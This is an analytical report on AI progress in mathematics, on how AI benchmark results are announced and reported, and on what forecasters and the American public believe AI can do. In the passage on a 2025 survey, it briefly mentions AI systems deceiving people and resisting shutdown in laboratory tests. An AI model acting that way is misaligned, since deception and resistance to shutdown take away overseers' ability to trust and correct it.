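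djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Several companies targeted famous problems, so the count doesn't show that AI can solve a third of the problems mathematicians pose. For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 major open problems, producing results on 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%.

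### Did the IMO score predict this?

The timing favours the optimists. Jung gave AI less than a year, and the 80-year-old Erdős problem was solved after ten months. Schmidt's prediction is harder to judge because nobody has defined a world-class mathematician, and the most impressive results came a few months after the year had ended. But his prediction was plainly not "pure fantasy". The skills that the IMO doesn't test held AI back for much less time than Davis and Marcus expected.

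The time a research problem takes people was a poor guide to how long a model would need. Litt and Riehl, two of the sceptics, had pointed out that research takes people thousands of times longer than a contest problem, which suggested that a model would need to work far longer too. But Leech and colleagues report that the October results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000, though the zeta result probably took much more. The time people take includes learning the background, teaching, sleeping and pursuing dead ends one at a time.

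Even so, a correct prediction doesn't show that the IMO score was a good reason for making it. Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU in 2023 also came before the research results, but hardly anyone would call it an early sign of them. Many measures of AI rose during these years, and in hindsight any of them would seem to have been a sign of what followed.

OpenAI also solved the open problems with newer models than those that won gold in 2025, and used more computing power for at least some of the results. There is little reason to think the medal-winning models would have proved the Unique Games Conjecture if development had stopped in July 2025. Almost a year later, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro still failed on about half of the First Proof problems, although its predecessor GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the USAMO that spring. Jung's forecast therefore assumed that the models would keep improving quickly. Whether someone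 had grounds to expect research results depended on that assumption, with or without the medal.

A better test would compare systems from the same period, to see whether those with higher IMO scores also did better research. There is little evidence of this kind, and it doesn't support the IMO as a predictor. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the celebrated scores in 2025, but Anthropic was first to prove VP ≠ VNP, and its models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores in July 2026, but neither company produced any of the three results above. These are only a few cases, and companies differ in how much effort they put into famous problems. But once several systems have 42 points, the score can't be used to tell which of them is ready for research, or whether a system will solve 6% or 60% of open problems.

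The 2025 IMO offered a useful clue about research mathematics, more in the method than in the score. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's model reasoned for longer and followed many lines of thought at once. It wrote complete proofs in ordinary prose, and there was no obvious reason why this approach should work only on school mathematics. Epoch AI rightly observed that the five solved problems needed little originality and mostly had a "just do what's obvious" style. The medal could therefore show that models had become reliable at careful reasoning, but not that they would have new ideas.

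By October, some mathematicians thought olympiad results had foretold research mathematics. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on the mathematics and AI blog Proofs and Prompts, includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, who had found that replacing one kind of geometric object with another could solve unexpected problems. OpenAI's model used this trick in what Sauer called "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Although the trick was Sauer's, choosing where to apply it is a large part of what research mathematicians do.

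### Is solving problems the point?

People chose the problems in OpenAI's October release and gave them to the model, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI can find good questions. They also don't show whether anyone now understands the mathematics better. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had raised this objection a month earlier in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

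The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem required new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign of them. Other mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. A company that treats famous problems as a benchmark can produce the solution and skip the rest. The medallists fear that many such results will leave mathematics with more answers and fewer people who understand them. Solved problems would then lose their construct validity as a measure of mathematical progress.

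OpenAI's solution that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, seemed to support them. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians learned little from the solution.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had helped mark Google's IMO proofs in 2024, did not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, and recalls discovering a useful fact about sequences when he was about 11 while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But he thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament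 was wrong. Gowers discloses that he had early, free access to OpenAI's models but that the company did not pay him.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives the blunter reply, saying he expects that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, including the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. In the other response, the researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most, but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing results, and argues that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

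Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof, but the medallists' worry about who will explain the proofs remains. The Unique Games proof shows how much work explaining one can take. The day after its release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. It contained a completely new construction, which Moshkovitz thought people could learn a lot from. Moshkovitz had to ask Astra for a clear statement of what one part of the construction achieved, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

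## Why do some gains make headlines while others go unnoticed?

Few people can check an olympiad proof, so most learn what AI can do from company announcements, or from the news reports and social media posts that follow them. How a company presents a result and what journalists compare it with can affect its reception more than the size of the gain does.

### What companies put in their announcements

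Developers normally announce a new model with tables and charts of test scores, which readers have learned to expect (Diakopoulos, 2025). The developer decides which scores to include. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they used 231 different ones. About 63% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most popular, the 2025 AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. MMLU ranked tenth, mostly because of developers who publish their models openly. Among closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, it ranked 35th.

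Anyone comparing two new models from their announcements may therefore find few tests in common. The 63% probably overstates this problem, because Baack and colleagues also counted models that make images, audio or video, for which a math test like the AIME is irrelevant. Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label for the test from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

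Criticism of a test seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after this report, roughly the share one would expect if developers had ignored it.

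Journalists often have little time to add the missing context. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* cites the researcher Felix Simon, who thinks journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto, who finds that they rarely check later whether a product worked as described. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan complains that readers then use the companies' numbers to decide which lab is ahead.

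Studies of what newspapers print are more favourable to journalists. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed three leading American dailies and found that the coverage was mostly cautious and dealt more with everyday uses than with a speculative future. The tone was more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool were discussing it. This is common on launch day, when few outsiders have had time to test the model.

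### The o3 model and the slowdown

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models bigger no longer improved them as much as before. The Information and Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and many articles about AI hitting a wall followed. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3.

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for Time, Lovely (2025) describes how much o3 raised benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real faults in open-source software, o3 scored about 72%, up from a best score of 4.4% a year earlier. On the hardest graduate-level science questions, the best model in June 2023 barely beat guessing. OpenAI's o1 overtook human experts in September 2024, and o3 improved on o1 by another 10% in December. Yet many mainstream news sites didn't mention o3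 in the following weeks. Around the time of the announcement, headlines in the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times suggested that AI was slowing down.

The slowdown reports and the o3 scores don't necessarily conflict. Sutskever's remark was about one method, training ever larger models, while o3 improved by reasoning at length before answering. Lovely also credits much of the progress on software tasks to better programs built around the models. A journalist could therefore have reported both, but "AI is slowing down" is a simpler story than "one way of improving AI is slowing down while another speeds up".

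OpenAI announced o3 at a bad time for getting public attention. It was five days before Christmas, and the model hadn't been released yet, so journalists couldn't try it. The technology site TechCrunch covered the announcement the same day, which suggests that the news mostly reached people who already followed AI. The results were also percentages on tests that most readers had never heard of, with no medal or well-known human rival.

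### One olympiad score, two stories

Unlike o3's tests, the IMO is an old contest with gold medals and teenage prodigies, and AI companies had talked about winning it for years. In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the interviewer recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already had an IMO gold medal on his slides when he was seeking funding in 2021. Many AI researchers also competed in mathematics when they were young, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*, so an olympiad result means more to them than most benchmarks do.

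OpenAI announced its score of 35 points on Saturday 19 July 2025, and Google announced the same score two days later. People then argued about whether OpenAI had taken attention away from the students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, who said that the companies working with the olympiad's organisers, which included Google, had agreed on 16 July to announce nothing until 28 July. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a coordinator for problem 6 said that the olympiad's jury and markers generally felt OpenAI's behaviour was "rude and inappropriate". Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so.

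Both sides may be telling the truth. The organisers had invited OpenAI to take part using formal proofs in Lean, but OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary prose. So it wasn't part of the group that agreed on the later date. Google didn't wait until the 28th either, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it had permission to go ahead.

OpenAI announced its result two days before Google, which won it a lot of attention on social media. But Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* led with Google, and its full headline added that OpenAI "also claims win". The article described the scores as a breakthrough in the race to build systems that can rival human intelligence. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) began with the five students who scored full marks, which neither model did.

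The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune published both versions. It ran the Reuters account on 24 July under the headline *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest*, and AFP's a day later under *Human mathematicians best AI in competition*.

Both headlines are accurate, but Reuters compared the models with the standard for a gold medal, while AFP compared them with the best students in the world. Gold required 35 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants reached it. The models scored 35, as did 45 contestants, while 22 scored higher and 563 scored lower.

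AFP's report became less accurate as it spread. The Malaysian newspaper The Sun ran a version in which humans "triumph" over AI. It also treated the fact that only about 10% of contestants won gold as a sign of humans' continued edge in mathematics, even though this means that about 90% of some of the world's best young mathematicians scored below the models.

When AI systems scored full marks in 2026, AFP announced that AI had caught up with humans. Only seven contestants had a perfect score, so the comparison was again with the very best humans. Richard Chen's report for the South China Morning Post, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), focused on a Chinese company reaching full marks first, and added under the headline that Google and OpenAI had scored only 35 the year before. The summary of NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School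 Math Test Perfectly* dated the perfect score to the 2024 olympiad, two years too early.

The best AI score at the Mathematical Olympiad rose by seven points a year from 2024 to 2026, but the headlines depended on which threshold it had crossed. If the gold cut-off in 2025 had been 36 instead of 35, the same five proofs would have earned a silver medal, and Reuters could not have reported a "milestone gold".

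Journalists can also use the headline "Humans beat AI" as long as any humans do better. A month before the perfect scores, Castelvecchi used a similar one in Nature for a test that compared AI with research mathematicians.

### GPT-5 and the crooked bars

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a livestream, after weeks of publicity. In one of its charts, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, and the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) found another mistake in a chart about deception, where the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

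The first chart spread quickly as a joke. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the charts in its written announcement. Futurism's *Off the Charts* accused OpenAI of trying to present a model's lower score as better than its predecessor's, and linked the mistake to research suggesting that newer models might be getting worse in some ways.

The numbers in the chart were better than the joke suggested. They came from SWE-bench Verified, the same programming test that o3 had done so well on:

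| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 52.8% |
| o3 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 74.9% |

People who had used GPT-4o and never turned on reasoning got a model that scored 22 points higher with GPT-5, while people who already used o3 gained less than six points. The gain over o3 was similarly small on the 2025 AIME. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports 94.6% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for o3, a difference of less than two questions out of 30, which could easily be luck. The users most likely to follow a launch closely and write about it probably had the least to gain.

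OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-5* that the gains on tests "show up in everyday use". EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 rollout proves product marketing still matters* reported that early users found the model sluggish and less capable than GPT-4o, and that some called it "kinda mid". Many complaints were about OpenAI's decisions to remove older models that people had grown attached to and to sharply reduce how often subscribers could use the new one. Those were fair reasons to be angry with the company, but they aren't evidence that GPT-5 was worse at solving problems.

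Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece, took the botched launch as a reason to doubt that OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). It also questioned whether a company that can't manage a product launch can be trusted with such a powerful technology. That question is reasonable, but a badly drawn chart is much better evidence of how carefully OpenAI prepared its slides than of how close it was to artificial general intelligence.

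### Why users may not notice a gain

The most direct reason is that most people weren't using the models that earned the high scores. Before GPT-5, anyone who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one from a menu. Willison (2025) quotes figures that Altman released three days after the launch:

| Users | Share using a reasoning model each day, before GPT-5 | Share after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | under 1% | 7% |
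| Plus ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

On any given day before August 2025, more than 99% of free users did not use reasoning models, which had made such large gains since September 2024. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) attributed the gap between OpenAI's expectations and the public's reaction to this limited use. Limited use explains why people had missed the earlier gains better than it explains why they disliked GPT-5, since the launch moved many of them to a stronger model. Even then, 93% of free users did not use reasoning on a typical day. Nobody outside OpenAI could use its olympiad model, and the company said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

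A better model also makes little difference to requests that the old one already handled well. Suppose both models always answer 95% of someone's requests correctly. On the other 5%, the new model succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the old one. A test of only those harder requests would show a gain of 30 points, but the user's overall success rate would rise only from 97% to 98.5%. At ten requests a week, that is one more good answer about every seven weeks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI, Anthropic reveal how users use AI*, a newsletter's summary of the two companies' own studies, reports that personal use was overtaking professional tasks and that people increasingly treated AI like a search engine. The old models were often good enough for these uses.

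Most users can't see a gain in specialist work even if they look for it. Lovely points out that few people do graduate-level science, and Piper argues in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* that improvements have moved into fields beyond most people's expertise. Someone who asks two models a hard chemistry question may get two fluent answers, one right and one wrong, and be unable to tell which is right. Even experts can misjudge how much a tool helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

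### Why one mistake can outweigh a high score

A simple mistake is likely to be more convincing to readers than a difficult achievement because they can check it themselves. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that two AI models had just solved five olympiad problems, but also said that AI lacks the "logic" needed for complex mathematics. It printed a screenshot in which ChatGPT, which was not one of those two models, multiplied 4,596 by 4,859 and got 22,325,364 instead of 22,331,964. A reader can check that multiplication on a phone in a few seconds, whereas checking the olympiad proofs takes an expert.

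Social media strengthens this effect because people share the funniest mistakes and ignore the ordinary right answers. A model that is right 99% of the time will make about 10,000 mistakes in a million requests, and a better one that is right 99.9% of the time will still make about 1,000. That is more than enough for people to share a new one every day, so they can see as many embarrassing screenshots as before even though the error rate has fallen by 90%. Lovely cites chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry", and complains that sceptics amplify such errors "triumphantly".

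The mistakes are still evidence that a model's abilities are uneven, as the results of Humanity's Last Exam also showed. But a single mistake can't show how often such mistakes happen or whether they are becoming rarer.

### Do benchmarks oversell AI, or do people miss its progress?

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into seeing AI systems as increasingly human-like. They say the scores also make AI seem too complicated for outsiders to understand, so users, journalists and policymakers feel unable to influence it. They advise readers to be sceptical of claims that AI can "reason", because the companies that promote these claims profit from them. Lovely has almost the opposite worry, that ordinary users see chatbots make silly mistakes and conclude that little has changed, so politicians may fail to prepare for systems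 that are far more capable than the public believes.

Branford and Kraft's best evidence concerns the tests and the companies' conduct. They cite a review of benchmarks in which Bean and colleagues found weak evidence for construct validity. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

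Their other main case is o3, which Lovely uses as an example of progress the public missed. OpenAI had promoted o3 partly with its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. This is a good reason to give the score less weight, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, and it doesn't affect o3's results in programming and science. Seven months after announcing o3, OpenAI had a model that could solve five new olympiad problems, which is hard to explain if the earlier gains were mostly an illusion.

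Neither side has much evidence about what the public thinks. Branford and Kraft make a philosophical argument with examples, including a Forbes report that GPT-4 beat 90% of would-be lawyers on the bar exam. They don't survey people who read such reports. Lovely relies on headlines from three outlets and the lack of coverage in others, but doesn't count how many outlets covered o3.

Larger studies of the news give only partial support to the idea that the press makes AI seem human. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 English-language articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Some described AI as having a human-like mind, but such descriptions were not dominant, and they varied more by outlet than by region. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States,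 the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. It found less hype than critics had assumed, and the newspapers tended to treat AI's advance as inevitable but its direction as open. Both studies end before o3. Even a cautious article can leave readers with an exaggerated idea of AI if they remember only "beats 90% of lawyers".

Overselling can also make progress harder to see. Someone who has read that a chatbot is as good as a lawyer or a scientist will expect it to behave like one, so an absurd answer to a simple question looks like proof that the whole claim was false. This happened with GPT-5 more than with most models. It scored higher than its predecessors on most of the tests in its launch post, but after weeks of promises, many people saw it as a step backwards.

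## What do forecasters and the public believe AI can do?

Polls about AI often mix up what people think it can do now, what they expect it to do later, and how they feel about it. CBS News (2025) asked about all three in a poll of 2,351 American adults on 24–26 March 2025. It found that 23% thought AI was better than humans at making medical diagnoses, and half were very concerned about people using AI to create false or misleading material. Among those with jobs, 42% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their field over the next ten years or so. Test results from early 2025 can help show whether the 23% were right about diagnoses, but not whether the number of jobs will fall or how worried people should be.

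The wording of a question can blur the difference between what people believe AI can do now and what they expect it to do later. In November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* asked Americans whether AI will be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. AI had already solved several by then, so someone who answered yes could have meant that AI had just done it or that it might by 2050.

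Forecasters are easier to check because they write down a number and a date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that papers routinely call AI progress fast, but few people say exactly how fast or whether anyone predicted it. There are good records of what people predicted for MMLU and the IMO.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems that are not multiple choice. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

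| Test and deadline | Forecast | Best score by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The forecasters made the first two predictions in 2021, and the third was their median in July 2022. They also gave a probability for each range of scores. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both of the 2022 results were far out in the tails of these forecasts, which means the forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely.

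The forecasters expected the best MATH score to nearly double in a year, from 6.9% in August 2021 to 12.7%, which Steinhardt thought was a lot of progress. Then a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3%, and its developers released the result on the day of the deadline. If they had released it a day later, the record at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

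The forecasters were still wrong to think such a jump almost impossible. Some blamed Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a separate forecast without that limit. Its members gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

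The forecasters' big mistakes were about language models, and progress on the other two benchmarks was closer to the forecasts. It was somewhat faster than predicted on a video recognition test and somewhat slower on a test with images altered to fool AI.

Hypermind forecasters also underestimated MMLU progress the following year. In July 2022, Steinhardt had warned that their forecast for 2023 was too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) checked the personal forecasts Steinhardt had published. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning Steinhardt had given a 41% chance of a lower score. The MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. Both scores were close to the middle of the forecasts, where results should usually fall if the forecasts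 are good.

Steinhardt listed the ways in which models might improve, such as more training on mathematics, and estimated how many points each would add. His method left out the gain from training larger models on more text, but it made large improvements easier to imagine than extending a trend line from a few low scores did. Forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, were about as accurate as Steinhardt's.

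People can disagree about whether a result meets a forecast, even when the forecast gives a number and a date. In August 2023 a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. Readers disagreed about whether this score should count towards later forecasts, because Steinhardt's rules didn't allow calculators and some contest problems become easy when a computer can try every possible answer.

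### Who expected AI to win olympiad gold?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of past predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that later happened:

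| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level IMO score by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result alone wouldn't prove that the superforecasters were careless, since events with a 2.3% probability do sometimes happen. Their low forecasts for all four results are harder to excuse. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the results weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would probably have been wrong about all four, so the table is best read as showing one large mistake, which the experts made to a lesser degree.

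The olympiad forecast was also narrowly decided. The 2025 models only just reached gold, so the people who had bet against it would have been right if the cut-off had been one point higher.

The participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. In 2024 these machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so the experts' advantage on AI doesn't show that experts forecast better in general.

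A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, and would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Yet the individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, but it would have predicted MMLU scores very badly.

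### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

Some well-known predictions about AI in 2025 were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several and compares them with what happened. Elon Musk had said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by 2025, which the collection rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. No o-series model solved one in 2025, but within a year of that deadline, other AI models had helped to settle both Navier–Stokes, as Brumfiel reported, and the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder recounts.

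People rarely post that they expect an ordinary year, so a collection of bold public predictions can't show that forecasters as a whole had become too optimistic. One forecaster who wrote down a whole set of predictions in January 2026 soon found some of them too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March the forecast for METR's time horizon (the length of software task that a model completes half the time) already looked clearly too low. The forecaster had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. This seemed wrong too after a run of AI proofs that summer, but was more ambiguous on a closer look.

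Other questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### What Americans thought AI was good at

The public's beliefs are harder to score because pollsters seldom ask for numbers. In May 2024 the research company Public First published a nationally representative poll of American adults. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found in *What does the public think about AI?* that people thought AI models were strongest at mathematics and weakest at sounding sympathetic. Many also thought the models had perfect memory and poor common sense. Dupont and colleagues say language models at the time were almost the opposite.

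People who believed in 2024 that AI was good at mathematics were wrong then, but would have been right by July 2026 without changing their minds. Chatbots in 2024 wrote fluent, friendly text but made mistakes in arithmetic, and as late as March 2025 no general-purpose model did well on the proofs in the American olympiad. By July 2026, AI systems had earned full marks at the IMO, and mathematics was one of their greatest strengths. The people who held this belief had probably been thinking of a calculator, so being right doesn't show that they foresaw this progress.

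The CBS News poll of March 2025 asked whether AI could do nine things "better, worse, or about the same as humans" today:

| Task | AI better | About the same | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find things on the internet | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| Analyze data | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Correct writing and grammar | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Produce accurate information | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| Create art | 25% | 28% | 47% |
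| Make medical diagnoses | 23% | 29% | 48% |
| Make financial and economic decisions | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| Provide customer service | 19% | 28% | 53% |
| Drive a car | 12% | 23% | 65% |

Exam scores don't measure how well AI drives or makes art, but they are somewhat relevant to whether it gives accurate information. GPT-4 had scored far above untrained people on MMLU two years before the CBS News poll, in which only a third of Americans thought AI was more accurate than humans. If respondents were comparing AI with an ordinary person answering from memory, most of them underestimated it. But the poll didn't specify which humans, and someone thinking of a specialist with time to look things up could reasonably have chosen "worse".

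The answer on medical diagnoses depends even more on what people had in mind. In the Oxford trial, models given the full written case named relevant conditions far more often than members of the public did with the same models' help. A respondent had good reason to think AI was worse than a doctor at diagnosing real patients, even though the models did very well on medical exams.

Respondents rated AI differently depending on the task. Among white Americans, the only group whose answers CBS News broke down by education, graduates were more impressed than others by AI's data analysis (72% said better, compared with 59%) and harsher about its art (60% said worse, compared with 46%). However, 59% of all respondents said they didn't use AI for anything.

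### Does AI think better than a professor?

In July 2026, the month AI systems first scored full marks at the IMO, YouGov asked 1,110 adult US citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33% said AI thinks better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Compared with the average college professor, 30% said better and 29% said worse. The margin of error was about four percentage points.

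These figures are surprisingly similar. If people were placing AI on a scale of ability, far fewer should think it beats a professor than think it beats the average person. The toddler comparison is stranger still, because AI's 45-point lead means that at least a quarter of respondents didn't say it thinks better than a toddler. Many people presumably don't count what a language model does as thinking, regardless of how many exam questions it answers.

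Other answers seem to reflect feelings about the people being compared with AI. AI led Donald Trump by 52% to 19% and Joe Biden by 51% to 17%. It also led Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, but the average person by only four. Most Americans lean towards one of those parties, so Democrats and Republicans are unlikely to be that much worse at thinking than the average American, and the larger gaps mostly come from respondents marking down the party they oppose.

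YouGov's more specific questions are better suited to a comparison with test scores:

| Questions that require | AI better than humans | AI worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

Americans' ranking of AI's abilities fits the record reasonably well, but their rating of its factual knowledge looks low. By 2026, the leading models had been far ahead of ordinary people on broad knowledge tests for more than three years, yet fewer than half of Americans said AI was better at factual knowledge. One possible reason is that users remember confident wrong answers, which a score on a four-option test doesn't capture.

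In July 2026, there was evidence for both answers on complex reasoning. Models could solve olympiad problems that almost nobody can, but the best agent completed only 16.1% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. People who said they used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on all three kinds of question. They may have learned what AI can do by using it, or they may use it more because they already thought highly of it.

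### A quiz about current abilities

The pollster Bryson Gillette came closer to a proper test of what people know. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. For each of 16 abilities, respondents chose between "already can", several dates in the future, "never" and "not sure". Bryson Gillette then counted their correct answers:

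| Correct answers out of 16 | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| 12 to 16 | 24% |
| 8 to 11 | 61% |
| 0 to 7 | 15% |

Bryson Gillette is generous in calling the middle group's knowledge moderate. If the quiz only checks whether someone knows that AI can or can't yet do each thing, a person who tossed a coin for every answer would average eight correct and land in the middle group 56% of the time. That person would reach the top group only about 4% of the time, so the 24% who reached it clearly knew something.

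Many respondents knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it couldn't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent someone from shutting it down. The pollster's answer about shutdown is disputable. A model that resists shutdown in a laboratory test "already can" do so in one sense, but a respondent could think the question was about chatbots in ordinary use.

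People's confidence was a poor guide to this kind of knowledge. In the CBS News poll, 67% of adults said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Bryson Gillette found that people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge often had views like those of the lowest scorers. For example, 46% of self-described experts and 39% of low scorers supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, two of the highest levels of support in the survey.

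### The expectations gap

People who agree about what AI can do today may still expect very different things of it. In August 2026 Anthropic asked mostly the same questions of 10,980 American adults, through the polling company Morning Consult, and 1,334 of its staff from every department. It asked when AI would be technically able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

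The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Their expectations for 2030 were far apart. The figures in this table come from that summary and from Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*:

| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
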